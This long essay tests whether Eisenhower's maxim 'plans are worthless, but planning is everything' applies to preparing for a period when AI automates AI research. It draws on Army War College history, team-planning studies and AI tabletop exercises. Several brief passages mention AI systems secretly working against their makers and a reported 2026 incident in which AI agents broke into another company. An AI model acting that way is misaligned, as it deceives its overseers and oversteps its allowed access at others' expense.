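# Limits of transferring military planning lessons to an AI critical period

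## What does the maxim about plans and planning claim?

"Plans are worthless, but planning is everything" is an American army saying that President Dwight D. Eisenhower made famous in a speech on 14 November 1957. Eisenhower had commanded the Allied forces in Europe in the Second World War, and people who prepare for many kinds of emergencies have quoted him since. The saying means, roughly, that a plan will turn out wrong when the crisis comes, but the work of writing it will still have been worthwhile.

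People who worry about very capable artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed the maxim. They expect a short period in which AI systems take over much of the work of building better AI systems, and companies and governments have to make major decisions quickly. Nobody can predict that period in detail, so the idea that planning is valuable even without accurate plans appeals to them. But the maxim comes from armies, which have trained planners, experience of earlier wars, commanders who can give orders, and an enemy. An AI crisis may have none of these. Whether the maxim holds in such a crisis depends on exactly what it means and on what makes it true in war.

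### Eisenhower's speech

The wording above is the Eisenhower Library's. Eisenhower was speaking to civilians. TIME reported an audience of 1,200 members of the National Defense Executive Reserve, which he had founded the year before. Defence was a pressing concern at the time. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik six weeks earlier, and The American Presidency Project's *Dwight D. Eisenhower*, a list of his speeches and papers, includes a broadcast address on "Our Future Security" from the day before the speech.

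Eisenhower's *Executive Order 10660* (1956) directed the Office of Defense Mobilization to set up a pool of people from government and the civilian economy who would train to fill executive posts in federal agencies in an emergency. Until an emergency came, they were only to train. Each agency had to work out its own part in the scheme, and by April 1956 an official was calling, in the CIA's *National Defense Executive Reserve* (1956), for a plan of action to settle how the CIA would take part.

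The National Archives' *Request for Records Disposition Authority* includes a 1982 manual for the Reserve, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) ran by then, and a count of about 2,300 members. Members served without pay for three-year terms, with their employers' consent, and trained at least once a year. Each had a particular post in an agency's emergency staffing table. FEMA conceded in the manual that officials might have to change these assignments or move people around in a real mobilization, which is Eisenhower's point that emergencies don't happen as planned.

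Eisenhower led up to the saying with a story, which the blogger Chemjobber (2015) quotes at length in *Quote of the day from Ike*. Before the First World War, officers at the Army's staff college at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, did their exercises on maps of Alsace-Lorraine and the Champagne, on what would become the Western Front. A group of reformers thought this silly and wanted maps of ground where the American Army might actually fight, so they brought in maps of places at home, including Gettysburg, Pennsylvania, and the area around Leavenworth. About two years later, the Army was fighting in Alsace-Lorraine and the Champagne.

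The dates in Eisenhower's story do not quite fit. He was retelling something from before his own time at Leavenworth, and the University of Illinois' *War Games!* (2016), an account of one of the American maps, places the change earlier. The Leavenworth schools were asking for an American map in 1908. They had issued twenty sheets of it by 1909, when work on the Gettysburg map had also begun, and they finished the other 49 sheets by 1913. The United States entered the war in 1917. Besides geography, price was a motive. The schools had been depending on a German map at about eighteen cents a sheet, and an officer could buy the first twenty sheets of the new one for thirty-five cents in all. Perhaps instructors went on using European maps for some years after the American ones came out, which would explain the two years in Eisenhower's story. More likely his story had shortened the gap.

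The moral still holds despite this, though the story supports it less directly than it seems to. The reformers guessed wrong about where the Army would fight, which illustrates the trouble with plans. But the old maps had shown the right ground, so a listener could just as well conclude that the Army should have kept its specific preparations and ignored the reformers. The story supports the value of planning only with a point that Eisenhower left out, which is that officers who had worked their problems on a map of Gettysburg had still learned how to move and supply troops, and could use that in France.

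Eisenhower then told the reservists that the first thing to do in an emergency was to take the old plans off the top shelf, "throw them out the window" and start again. But he said that someone who had not been planning could not start to work, "intelligently at least". The purpose of planning was to stay "steeped in the character of the problem".

Eisenhower himself took the saying from the Army and applied it to civilians who would be running parts of the government. These reservists were still in a situation close to the military one, because they had assigned posts, some training and a President who could call them up, and the emergency most of them had in mind was probably a war. Applying the saying to AI is a much bigger departure from military planning.

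### Earlier and later versions

According to Quote Investigator's *Plans Are Worthless, But Planning Is Everything* (2020), Eisenhower had already used a version of the saying in a 1950 letter, crediting it to an unnamed soldier: "Peace-time plans are of no particular value, but peace-time planning is indispensable." A British war correspondent had written in 1877 that plans lose their worth once the fighting starts, but he added that everything then depends on the inspiration of the moment, which is nearly the opposite of Eisenhower's view. Winston Churchill wrote in a memoir that the best generals arrive at the results of planning without being tied to plans, because in battle "the other fellow interferes all the time".

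In another common version, plans are useless but planning is indispensable. Richard Nixon, Eisenhower's vice-president, attributed those words to him in *Six Crises* (1962), as the quotation site WIST (2010) notes. In Nixon's account, Eisenhower was talking about preparing for battle, whereas the 1957 speech was about emergencies.

These differences in wording change the claim. "Indispensable" means that people cannot do well without planning. "Everything", taken literally, means that planning is enough, which is false because an army also needs troops, weapons and some luck. Eisenhower's remark that people who haven't been planning can't start work intelligently amounts to the weaker claim, which is more sensible and is the one worth testing. The 1950 letter is also milder about plans, and it concerns only those made in peacetime, before people know whom they will fight or when.

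### Two claims in one sentence

A 1957 Wall Street Journal editorial remarked that some people who heard the speech reacted as if Eisenhower were talking in riddles. The maxim stops being puzzling once one separates its two claims, that the written plan will not fit the event and that planning still leaves people with something useful. Either could be true without the other. A fire brigade's plan for a particular warehouse may fit the fire very well, and a committee may spend a year on a plan that fits no event and learn nothing from the planning.

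Eisenhower argued for the negative claim by saying that an emergency is by definition unexpected, and so will not happen the way one has planned for it. This definition shows only that the plan will be wrong somewhere, because an emergency can be unexpected in one respect and familiar in others. The date of Florida's next hurricane is unknown, but people know that it will bring wind and flooding, and local officials know roughly which roads will flood. How wrong the plan will be is a question of fact, and the answer will differ from one kind of emergency to another.

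Military thinkers give three reasons why plans fall short in war. The first is that a plan can only reflect the information its writers had at the time, as a former planner observed in a 2016 piece for NDU Press, the publisher of the US National Defense University. The second is that the enemy sees the move and changes his own. Churchill had this in mind, as did the Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke, who wrote that no plan reaches with certainty beyond the first contact with the enemy's main force. The third is what Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, called friction, the buildup of small mishaps that makes everything in war harder than it was on paper. These causes are separate, so a crisis that lacks one may well have the others, and the maxim's negative claim about plans could hold outside war in a weaker form.

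Some planners reject the word "worthless." One, commenting on Quote Investigator's article after many years in city and military planning, called the phrase catchy but inaccurate. The armed forces keep contingency plans for almost everything, test them in exercises with allies, and return to them as a crisis approaches. A written plan also records what the participants have agreed to. As evidence, the commenter cited Iraq, where American forces carried out two wars very well after a great deal of planning and then handled the occupation terribly. That example doesn't show whether the plans or the planning helped, because the wars had plenty of both. The upkeep of contingency plans is stronger evidence, since an army that believed its plans were worthless would not keep revising them. Eisenhower's advice makes most sense for a plan that no one has touched for years.

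The maxim's positive claim, "planning is everything," doesn't specify what planning leaves behind. The planner at NDU Press took Eisenhower to mean that the skills people developed while planning mattered more than the plans they produced, but those skills are only part of what planning leaves behind.

### What planning leaves behind

Planning can produce four things that remain useful after the plan itself is abandoned: knowledge, working relations, practised routines and long-lead items. They come about in different ways, and planning does not produce them automatically.

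Eisenhower was describing knowledge when he spoke of being steeped in a problem. The Leavenworth map, for example, had scales showing how far troops on foot or horseback travel in a minute, and officers could lay separate cardboard scales across it to work out how long a column would take to reach a bridge. An officer who had done this many times would have a sense of marching times that he could use with any map. Decision-makers gain this kind of knowledge only if they do the studying themselves, or at least stay close to those who did. It remains useful only while the subject stays the same. The scales didn't cover motor vehicles, so an officer who moved his men by lorry in 1918 had to learn travel times again.

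Working relations come from repeated contact between the people who will have to deal with one another. For example, a railway manager in the Reserve might spend a few days each year with officials of the agency he would join in an emergency. When the emergency comes, he knows whom to call and who will give him a straight answer, even if the plan they discussed no longer applies. FEMA asked agencies to design their training partly to build these relations. The relations end when people change jobs, and an organization that writes its plan alone doesn't build any, however good the plan is.

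A practised routine is something a group can do without working it out again. Office staff who have walked down the back stairs in every fire drill will tend to take them in a real fire. Routines need repetition, someone to notice and correct mistakes, and a crisis that calls for the action people rehearsed. The minimum for reservists was one training session a year, which is not much repetition, so the Reserve probably did more to help its members get to know each other than to build routines.

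Long-lead items are things needed in a crisis that take too long to make once it has begun, such as a factory, a legal power or an agreement. The reservists' security clearances are a modest example. An agency had to investigate each candidate and clear them for secret material beforehand, and could hardly have started in the week after an attack. Someone must have money or authority in quiet times and be willing to use it on something that may never be needed. The forecast also has to be at least roughly right, which is a problem because, if the negative claim holds, the forecast behind the plan will be wrong. Knowing how to move troops was useful in both Kansas and France, but a factory that makes the wrong shell does not meet the need. A careful planner would therefore favour items that many different emergencies would require, such as clearances.

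Planning helps only if people have time to use what they learned from it. When Eisenhower told the reservists to throw out the old plans and start once more, he assumed they would have days or weeks to make new ones.

### The AI critical period

The AI critical period is the months or few years in which AI takes over much of AI research and people must make the main decisions about it. Many writers on the subject call this period "crunch time".

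People prepare for an AI critical period because they expect AI development to speed up. Human researchers have always limited how quickly one generation of AI systems could follow another. If AI systems do most of that research, stronger systems could arrive faster than company boards, regulators and legislatures are used to making decisions. Those decisions would include whether to keep training stronger systems, how far to trust existing ones, whom to tell about them and who may use them. Safety researchers also prepare because much of the most useful work on making such systems safe may become possible only when there are such systems to experiment on, so a large share of it would fall within the critical period. On this view, people can prepare mostly by equipping whoever will be doing the work then. Nobody can be sure that the period will come, or when. The case for preparing requires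 only a fair chance that it will come and a heavy loss if people are unready.

The proposed preparations closely resemble the products of planning. They include having researchers learn now what they would otherwise have to learn under pressure, and getting small groups used to working closely together. Some people propose drills in which a team spends a day pretending that a laboratory has just announced a startling new system, or tries to do two months' work in a week. Safety researchers would also need access to the most advanced systems, and negotiating it would have to start early because it takes time.

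### When a lesson transfers

Applying a lesson from war to AI is an argument by analogy. Paul Bartha's entry on analogy in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* surveys philosophers' work on what makes such arguments good or bad. An analogical argument compares a familiar case, the source, with a new one, the target. The two share some known features, the source has a further feature, and one infers that the target has it too.

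One of his examples comes from pharmacology. In 1934 Otto Schaumann was testing compounds similar in structure to morphine as treatments for spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that meperidine would also relieve pain, and tests on animals and then on people confirmed it. The curved tails supported his guess because there was reason to think that whatever caused them was connected to pain relief. The number of similarities between the two drugs added little support.

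In his book *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), Bartha turns this into two conditions. The first, prior association, is that the source must show a clear connection between the shared features and the feature one wants to carry over. The second, potential for generalization, is that there must be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target. A disanalogy, meaning a difference between the two cases, is critical when it bears on that connection, and it then defeats the argument. Other differences do little to weaken it. An argument that meets both conditions makes its conclusion plausible enough to take seriously but does not prove it.

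A lesson about military planning transfers to a new case if the cause that makes it true in war is also present there. For example, officers who have exercised together cooperate better in battle, presumably because each has learned how the others work. Nurses and ambulance crews who have trained together have learned the same about each other, so the lesson carries over to a civilian emergency such as a train crash. It does not carry over to a hospital that replaces half its staff every year, even if the hospital belongs to the army.

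Applying the test takes some care, because a lesson with several causes, like the negative claim, can lose one and still hold. The AI critical period may also supply a cause that war lacks. Some differences strengthen a lesson. If AI changes circumstances faster than war does, plans for the AI critical period should become outdated even sooner than war plans. The harder part is identifying the cause, since Eisenhower offered only an anecdote and a definition. The best candidates for the cause are the conditions under which knowledge, working relations, practised routines and long-lead items arise.

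### Four disanalogies

Armies have planning staffs, made up of officers trained at length to prepare plans full-time for a commander who can order people to carry them out. Eisenhower was a student at the Army War College in 1927 and 1928. *Eisenhower and the Interwar AWC* reports that the college's curriculum between the world wars centred on war planning and the work of the War Department's General Staff. The benefits he saw in planning may depend on the planners being trained officers like him. The people preparing for the AI critical period are mostly researchers, executives and officials with other jobs.

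Armies have also used their doctrine, the agreed way of fighting that they teach, in earlier wars, and officers revise it after each one. Nobody has been through an AI critical period, so people could study and rehearse for it diligently and still learn things that are false, or practice routines for the wrong event, with nothing to check them against.

Militaries also follow the principle of unity of command, under which everyone working towards one objective answers to one commander. That commander can have thousands of people carry out a routine at once, and can commit money years ahead to items with long lead times. In an AI critical period, rival companies and governments would probably make the decisions, and none of them answers to the others.

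Finally, the enemy is one of the main reasons plans fail in war. An AI critical period may have no enemy in the ordinary sense, though it would have competitors, and some researchers think AI systems themselves could work against the people who run them. The planner who disliked the word "worthless" said that city plans are far more static and predictable than military ones, and that cities have no enemy trying to destroy them. If that is the right explanation, the lack of an enemy would weaken the negative claim and make written plans worth more than Eisenhower allowed, whereas the lack of staffs, experience or command would weaken the positive one.

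## Does planning help people who are not trained planners?

The officers who turned the maxim into an Army saying had spent years learning how to plan. If planning helps only people with that training, the maxim's positive claim may hold for armies but be of little use to people preparing for an AI critical period.

Staff officers have schooling, full-time posts, a commander who will use their work, and war games in which they repeatedly test their plans and learn where the plans fail. Armies provide all of these together, so it is hard to tell which one produces the benefit. The US Army War College between the world wars helps separate them, because its students had the schooling and the war games but no commander waiting for their plans.

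### Eisenhower's year at the War College

Bruscino's *Developing Strategists* reconstructs the 1927–28 course from the college's archives. Bruscino teaches there and wants reformers to stop dismissing its past, so his verdict on the old course is probably generous. The course ran from September to June. Its ninety or so full-time students were mostly majors and lieutenant colonels, and most had already graduated from the staff college at Fort Leavenworth. A few came from the Navy and the Marines.

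The teaching would look familiar to a civilian. The faculty divided the students into committees, which researched questions and presented their answers to the whole class for debate. There were no grades. A committee's chairman could not give orders, whatever his rank, and had to rely on tact. Every problem had to be real, either historical or current. Eisenhower's group in the supply course, for instance, worked out what a force of 40,000 men would need to land at Vera Cruz and march on Mexico City, down to the number of hospital beds and the names of the actual supply and medical units that would go along.

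In April and May the class combined all this into a complete plan for a war against Britain, which the Army code-named Red. Students took the parts of the Army Chief of Staff, the Chief of Naval Operations and their staffs, and the faculty asked for a plan that would work and was ready to sign. Afterwards the students played it out in a war game and drove out to see the terrain. Eisenhower's group inspected the New Jersey coast for places where an enemy might land.

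The Army never fought that war, and the plan was wrong about the enemy, since Eisenhower was commanding British troops in Normandy in 1944. The faculty would not have minded much, because the college's job was never to write the Army's real war plans, although its papers sometimes reached the General Staff. Colonel Lytle Brown, the assistant commandant, wrote in 1927 that the college's "results lie mainly in the minds of those who study there". Eisenhower's maxim made a similar point thirty years later.

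Just over half of the roughly 1,800 officers who graduated from the college between the wars became generals, and 29 of the 34 men who commanded an Army corps in the Second World War had attended it. These figures don't show how much the college helped, because the Army sent officers it already thought well of and would have promoted many of them anyway. Douglas MacArthur commanded in the Pacific without having attended.

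Better evidence comes from cases where knowledge can be traced from the classroom to a later job. In December 1927 Eisenhower sat on a committee that drew up a scheme for the President to control industry in wartime. In 1930, at the War Department, he wrote the country's first detailed plan for industrial mobilization, and Bruscino finds that it closely mirrored the committee's report. The course also let officers build working relations across services. According to his biographer, George Kenney, later one of MacArthur's air commanders, had no other chance between the wars to discuss air and sea operations with naval officers. Nearly all the graduates who left a record praised the course. The exception was Omar Bradley, who thought the war planning unrealistic and often felt he was wasting his time, but still did very well in the war.

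Civilians could have done most of this. J. Lawton Collins, who both studied and taught there, recalled that the instructors knew no more about the subjects than the students did and simply posed questions worth working on. A group of AI researchers could not easily set aside as much time, however. The students did almost nothing else for ten months, and they worked together in person. The Army decided against a correspondence version largely because students could not play the war games by mail.

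### Experiments on ordinary teams

Psychologists have tested planning on people with no military training, usually students. Much of this work is about shared mental models. A mental model here is a person's understanding of the task and of who does what, and a team shares one when its members' understandings roughly match. Two paramedics who share a mental model can work on a patient almost in silence, because each knows what the other is about to need.

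*Planning, shared mental models, and coordinated performance* (Stout and colleagues, 1999) studied teams of undergraduates doing a surveillance and defence task. Teams that planned effectively had more closely shared mental models, communicated more efficiently when the workload was high, and coordinated better. During the busiest periods, coordination depended on how team members communicated. So planning seems to have helped by changing how people talked once they were too busy to explain themselves. Able students may be good at both planning and the task, which would exaggerate the link between planning and performance, but the mechanism is plausible.

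Another experiment tested the second half of that chain. *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000) describes 56 pairs of undergraduates who flew missions in a PC flight-combat simulation. Each student separately judged how the parts of the task, and the parts of the teamwork, related to one another, and an algorithm compared the two partners' answers. Pairs whose answers agreed more worked together better and performed better, and the gain in performance came entirely through the better teamwork.

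Hoeft (2006), in *Investigating the Mechanisms That Drive Implicit Coordination in Teams*, complicates this. In implicit coordination, teammates supply each other's needs without being asked, as the two paramedics do. In 60 two-person teams, the quality of each person's own mental model was the best predictor of when this began, and how closely the two models matched predicted it less well. If that result holds generally, much of the benefit of planning comes from the knowledge individuals gain, and agreement within the team matters less than the phrase "shared mental model" suggests. Someone who studies a problem alone would then get a good part of the benefit.

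Evidence from military units is more mixed. Some elements of planning have been associated with higher computer-predicted performance scores, but independent expert assessments of the same units did not show this association.

Armies also benefit a lot from discussing an exercise afterward. In an after-action review, or debrief, the participants work out for themselves what happened in a specific event and why, and decide what to do differently next time. The review is meant to help them learn, not to assign blame. The US Army has done this for decades, and hospitals and airlines have adopted it. Planning is a frequent subject of these discussions. In one kind of Navy training for air wings, well over half of the debrief topics concerned how crews had planned or briefed their missions.

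*Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined the results of 46 samples, covering 2,136 individuals and teams. More than half of the samples came from medical settings. Because the studies measured different things, the results were converted to standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. On average, people who had debriefed performed 0.67 standard deviations better than people who had not.

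They describe this as a 25 per cent improvement, which matches a middle-ranked team's climb from the 50th percentile to about the 75th, not a 25 per cent rise in scores. That is still a large gain from sessions that averaged 18 minutes. Keiser and Arthur (2020), in *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of the after-action review (or debrief)*, later pooled 61 studies, with 915 teams and 3,499 individuals, and found a somewhat larger effect of 0.79.

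The average effect is more reliable than the subgroup results. Three samples in the earlier analysis had enormous effects, and without them the average falls to 0.54. Many of the studies did not assign people to groups at random. Debriefs with a facilitator worked about three times as well as those without one, but only two samples had no facilitator. Team debriefs appeared to work best, with an effect of 1.20, when researchers measured the performance of the team as a whole. Without the samples that had extreme results, that effect falls to 0.55, not far above the 0.41 found when researchers scored team members individually.

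So people without a staff officer's training do gain from planning and from reviewing what they did, but two features of the experiments limit how far that result generalizes. The people who planned or debriefed then did the task themselves, soon afterwards. The task was also of the kind they had prepared for, and they often did it several times, with an average of more than three debriefs in each study. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli list as an open question whether someone who debriefs with one team carries the benefit into the next. War College graduates had to retain the benefit of their training for ten or fifteen years, and AI safety researchers may have to carry theirs from one employer to another.

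### Who plans for the AI critical period

The planners for an AI critical period are scattered. Safety teams inside the AI companies plan for their own models, including what tests to run before a release and what to do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute spend most of their effort on testing models, and advise ministers. The AI Futures Project, a small non-profit organization, writes detailed forecasts, and is best known for *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how AI might take over AI research. RAND, a research organization with a long history of work for the American military, has a Center for the Geopolitics of AGI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.)

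The RAND centre asks what societies need to plan for now, and which investments would be useful even if a feared risk never appears. According to RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, a common finding of this research is that people must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives. That is true almost by definition for things that take a long time to produce. But the experiments suggest that knowledge and practised routines might fade if people plan much too early, so someone would have to keep renewing them.

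In early 2025 some safety researchers complained that hardly anyone had published a detailed plan. They thought that AI able to replace a leading company's best researchers might arrive by 2027, and they imagined such a company offering to follow any plan they gave it that caused no more than three months' delay. They thought the existing lists of suggestions fell well short of what they would want to give it. They wanted the companies to publish their own plans, minus the secrets, so that academics, governments and others could find the flaws. The companies' published safety frameworks set out in general terms how they would handle dangerous abilities in their models, but did not go into enough detail.

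People can learn a lot from writing a plan for an AI critical period. One researcher who drafted such a plan found it a good exercise in deciding what mattered most. The draft's top two priorities were keeping an advanced model's weights from being stolen and ensuring that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research is not secretly working against its makers. After setting these priorities, the researcher could see that some of the security work would take years and that companies had to start it before it felt urgent. Someone who skims the finished plan learns the conclusions but little of the reasoning behind them.

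The draft also had gaps that a planning staff might have caught. It assumed that governments would not react in time, and critics pointed out that this left out all the work that might make a government act, or act sensibly. The researcher was not a security specialist and asked for help from people who were. At the War College, Eisenhower's class had to consider personnel, intelligence, operations and supply in turn before anyone wrote a war plan, partly because each man's plan would otherwise cover only the things he understood. AI planners mostly lack that breadth and write plans within their own specialty, whether technical research or policy. An easy way to make up for some of this is to have people from the other specialty read a draft early, while the author is still willing to change it.

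Planning also depends on habits that an organization may not have. Some of the same people think that a company building AGI needs everyone, from leaders to interns, to put safety first, and that only militaries have such a culture, if anyone does. They doubt that companies could develop it in two or three years. This seems right, and it favors plans that depend little on culture, such as a written rule about who must approve a training run.

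A newer proposal asks organizations that work on AI policy to prepare for a "February 2020" moment, when AI suddenly becomes the most important political issue in the country. Its model is the early weeks of the Covid pandemic. Each organization picks the one to three crises it thinks most likely and writes a checklist for each, with specific tasks its staff could start at once. It updates the checklists twice a year. It also uses each checklist to work out what it would wish it had done before the crisis, and starts on those things now.

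People who recommend the checklists accept that organizations will probably plan for the wrong crises. They still prefer an imperfect plan to what their colleagues usually say they would do, which is roughly to fly to Washington and talk to everyone they know. The idea comes from people in AI policy, who admit that not all of them have finished their own checklists.

Some people who helped respond to the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, have said that planning inspired by this idea was very helpful. That is encouraging, but the account is second-hand and concerns a smaller crisis than the one the checklists are for. Nobody has compared responders who had planned with responders who hadn't, and people who make plans are inclined to think well of them afterwards. It would be worth asking those responders which items on their lists they used.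 If they used few but still found the planning helpful, that would be modest support for the maxim.

### Planners who will not be deciding

In an army, the planners work for the person who will carry out the plan. Brown told Eisenhower's class that a general staff officer is a close and confidential assistant to his commander and should look at every question as the commander would. People at non-profits or universities write many of the plans for an AI critical period, and they do not work for the company executives, presidents and ministers who will make the decisions. Those leaders may never have read the plans.

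Planning of this kind still produces knowledge and working relationships, but the planners gain them rather than the people who would have to act. Suppose a research group spends six months on a plan for what the government should do if an AI company loses control of a model. By the end, its members understand the problem and know one another well, but the officials who would have to respond have only a document. If the maxim is right about documents, this one will be out of date and worth less than what the group gained by writing it.

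The Army had a version of this problem. In November 1927 Eisenhower, then a student, chaired a committee on the General Staff whose report recommended abolishing the War Plans Division, which wrote the Army's war plans. The committee argued that leaving war planning to a small separate group encouraged the other divisions to treat it as somebody else's job, so their senior officers, who knew most about personnel or supply, had little say in the plans. It wanted each division to do its own share of the planning, under a board of the division heads. In March 1942 George Marshall, the Army's Chief of Staff, replaced the War Plans Division with the Operations Division, which both planned and directed operations. Eisenhower, who was running the old division by then, was delighted, although Marshall had not taken the idea from him.

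Many AI planners are in a weaker position than the War Plans Division, which at least belonged to the same headquarters as the people it planned for. Whether this matters depends on what they are planning. A company's safety team that plans how to monitor its own models will do the monitoring itself. It is in much the same position as the students in the experiments, so its planning ought to help for the same reasons. But the company's executives decide whether to hold back a profitable model, and a safety team can plan for that decision in great detail without the executives learning anything.

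Commanders have staffs to do much of their planning, and a president could likewise call in the people who wrote a plan. Experts have been available in past crises. Ben Bernanke, an economist who had spent much of his career studying the Great Depression, was chairman of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, when the financial crisis of 2008 came. Anthony Fauci had spent decades on epidemics when Covid reached the United States. Advocates of the "February 2020" checklists cite both men to show that people in a crisis draw on what they already know, because they have no time to learn. But both were already in their posts, with the authority and contacts that went with them, so nobody had to find them or be persuaded to listen. They also owed their knowledge mostly to long careers, and only partly to anything one would call planning. These examples support getting knowledgeable people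 into the relevant jobs early, which a think tank's report does not do by itself.

The army had the same people plan and command at different points in their careers. War College graduates went on to both staff posts and commands, so a man who had planned one year might be deciding a few years later. AI organizations could do something similar on a smaller scale. A policy group can lend a researcher to a government office for a year. An executive can spend a day working through a crisis plan with the safety team that drafted it, and a group outside government can build relations with the junior officials who will brief ministers. The "February 2020" checklists do well in this respect, since an organization writes one about its own actions and its own staff will carry it out. They also rely on their users having got to know officials and their assistants well before the crisis.

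### Can tabletop exercises replace staff training?

A tabletop exercise seems like an obvious shortcut because it takes hours or days, while the War College took ten months. It can also bring together the people who will make the decisions and people who have studied the problem.

The best known exercises on AI differ mainly in who plays and which roles they take. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game researchers designed to explore the strategy of AI development, teams play governments and leading AI companies that make research and policy decisions over several simulated years. Its facilitators have described 43 games over four years. They saw races between teams make the situation less stable, and came to think that cooperation between countries was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. While writing *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project ran about 25 exercises in which participants played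 roles such as the American president, the head of an AI company and the AI systems themselves. In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants play senior American national security officials after an AI crisis has begun.

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising based their conclusions on observation, without a comparison group. A game's designers also decide the consequences of racing and the benefits of an agreement, so players who learn that races are dangerous may be learning what the designers already believed. These limits are no reason to avoid the games, but 43 games are not 43 pieces of evidence about the real world. They are more informative about the players, such as how often people who promised to cooperate at the start had stopped doing so by the third round.

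The exercises look more promising as training, and the research on debriefs is a rough guide to when they help. Most of the samples that Tannenbaum and Cerasoli collected came from simulations, and once they set aside three extreme results, debriefs worked about as well in simulated settings as in real ones. A facilitated discussion at the end of an AI exercise is therefore probably more useful than another hour of play. But the studies measured whether people did better the next time, and many people who take part in an AI exercise will not have one. Someone who plays the national security adviser for one afternoon might well learn something, but nobody will see her use it.

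Another difference is that the War College's students had written the plan they were playing, after seven months of studying the forces and the ground, so when the game went badly they knew which of their assumptions had failed. Participants in an AI exercise usually first see the situation when a facilitator presents it. They learn how they would react on instinct, but they can test a plan only if they bring one.

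An exercise can do little for working relations unless the players will deal with one another again. If a company's head of security plays through a stolen-model scenario with the official she would have to call, she learns what he will want to know first and how long he takes to get an answer from his superiors. Swapping roles can help too, since training people in one another's jobs is an established way to give a team a shared mental model. An AI company's lawyer who has played the regulator for a day should be better at guessing what a real one will ask.

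The exercise most like staff training would be a fairly dull one in which the same ten people, all playing their real jobs, run through their own plan every few months and then discuss what went wrong with a facilitator for twenty minutes. Executives will make the decisions in a crisis, but they are the hardest people to get to attend. When an executive sends a deputy, the deputy gains the knowledge instead, which is useful if the executive will ask the deputy for advice during the crisis.

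## Can anyone plan for a crisis that has never happened?

If a company's executives and safety staff rehearsed their crisis plan every few months, they would probably get better at carrying it out. They might still be rehearsing for the wrong crisis, and they could not learn this from the rehearsals alone. Armies find out in wars whether they prepared for the wrong crisis, but the people preparing for an AI critical period have no such test.

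Armies have sometimes had to plan for a crisis that had never happened. American forces spent decades planning for a war between nuclear powers, which nobody has ever fought, and in the 1950s the US Army reorganized its divisions for one. Civilian organizations have planned for reactor accidents, enormous oil spills and new diseases. Some of this planning helped and some did harm, and lack of experience explains only part of the difference.

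### How armies revise their doctrine

Military doctrine starts as a best guess about how to fight, which officers write into manuals and units train by. In war, the enemy exposes its flaws. Units report what happened, and officers work out which failures came from the doctrine rather than from bad luck or poor training, then revise the manual. This process depends on senior officers being willing to accept that their manual was wrong.

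In 1934, US Marine Corps officers wrote a manual on landing on defended beaches, though the Corps had almost no experience of it. They had studied Gallipoli, the Turkish peninsula where Allied troops landed in 1915 and had to withdraw months later. Over the next few years the Marines tested their ideas in exercises with the fleet and found that the Navy's boats were poor at putting men ashore quickly. In November 1943 they attacked Tarawa, a Pacific atoll. The tide was too low for the boats to cross the reef, so many men had to wade hundreds of yards under fire, and about 1,000 Marines died. For later landings the Marines got many more tracked vehicles that could crawl over a reef, and the Navy practised its shelling on copies of Tarawa's bunkers.

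The Marines developed much of their doctrine before they had a battle to test it in, by studying another force's failure and running exercises with real boats in the surf. They could learn the rest only in combat.

Armies can also learn the wrong lessons from war. According to *The Pentomic Era* (Bacevich, 1986), a history of the US Army between the Korean and Vietnam wars, commanders in Korea who could no longer aim for victory began to judge units by what they could count, such as patrols sent out and ammunition fired. Artillery officers earned praise for the number of rounds they fired, regardless of what they hit. The pressure to produce the right numbers also made commanders' reports less reliable, and an army that revises its doctrine from unreliable reports will not improve it much.

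### Planning for nuclear war

When Robert McNamara became Secretary of Defense in 1961, he brought a group of young analysts, nicknamed "the Whiz Kids", to the Pentagon. According to Wang, in *The Logic of Nuclear Exchange and the Refinement of American Deterrence Strategy*, one of them, aged 29, settled an argument about nuclear plans by saying, "General, I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." Other writers usually credit the line to Alain Enthoven, an economist who had come from RAND. But Enthoven had turned thirty a few months before McNamara took office, and the story may have been embellished. Prager and Kaptanoglu (2022) make the same point about nuclear war: "we are all arm-chair generals, equally lacking in experience".

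The retort is only half right. The general had not fought a nuclear war, but he probably knew a lot about how orders go astray and how tired crews behave, which would matter in one. The analyst could calculate how many bombers would survive a surprise attack, and scientists had measured blast and fire in tests. Nobody knew how governments and populations would behave once the bombs fell. An unprecedented event usually has familiar parts, and planners can learn about those from experience, calculation and tests.

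Cold War planners had to imagine much of what a nuclear war would be like. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) examines the war games that RAND analysts played about nuclear conflict. In *The Cold War Conception of Nuclear Reality*, Oakes (1993) describes how, within months of the end of the Second World War, American officials began planning to mobilize the public for a third, in a country that had never been through heavy bombing. Kent recalls in *Thinking About America's Defense*, his memoir of a career in Air Force planning, that the armed services bought their nuclear weapons separately and planned for them without much coordination.

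Nobody could correct mistakes in plans for nuclear war by trying the plans out, but some of the mistakes had effects outside nuclear war. Enthoven (2024) writes in *Military Vs. Civilian* that Air Force leaders in the 1950s thought all wars would be nuclear, and bought the F-105, an aircraft designed mainly to deliver nuclear weapons. His office stopped buying it in favour of the Navy's F-4, which he considered a much better fighter for conventional war. He was defending his own decision, though he says that plenty of Air Force pilots privately agreed with him. He also takes credit for "controlled response", a doctrine meant to replace firing everything at once, and says that every president since Kennedy has supported some version of it. There has been no nuclear war in the more than sixty years since, and there is still no way to tell whether the doctrine made one less likely or less terrible,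 or made no difference.

### The Pentomic division

When Eisenhower told the reservists in November 1957 that planning was everything, the Army was reorganizing for nuclear war, partly because of his own policy. He relied on the threat of nuclear bombing to deter the Soviet Union. This favoured the Air Force, and by 1957 the Army received only 22 per cent of the defence budget, according to *The Pentomic Transition* (Byler, 2020). Army leaders needed to show that soldiers still had a part to play.

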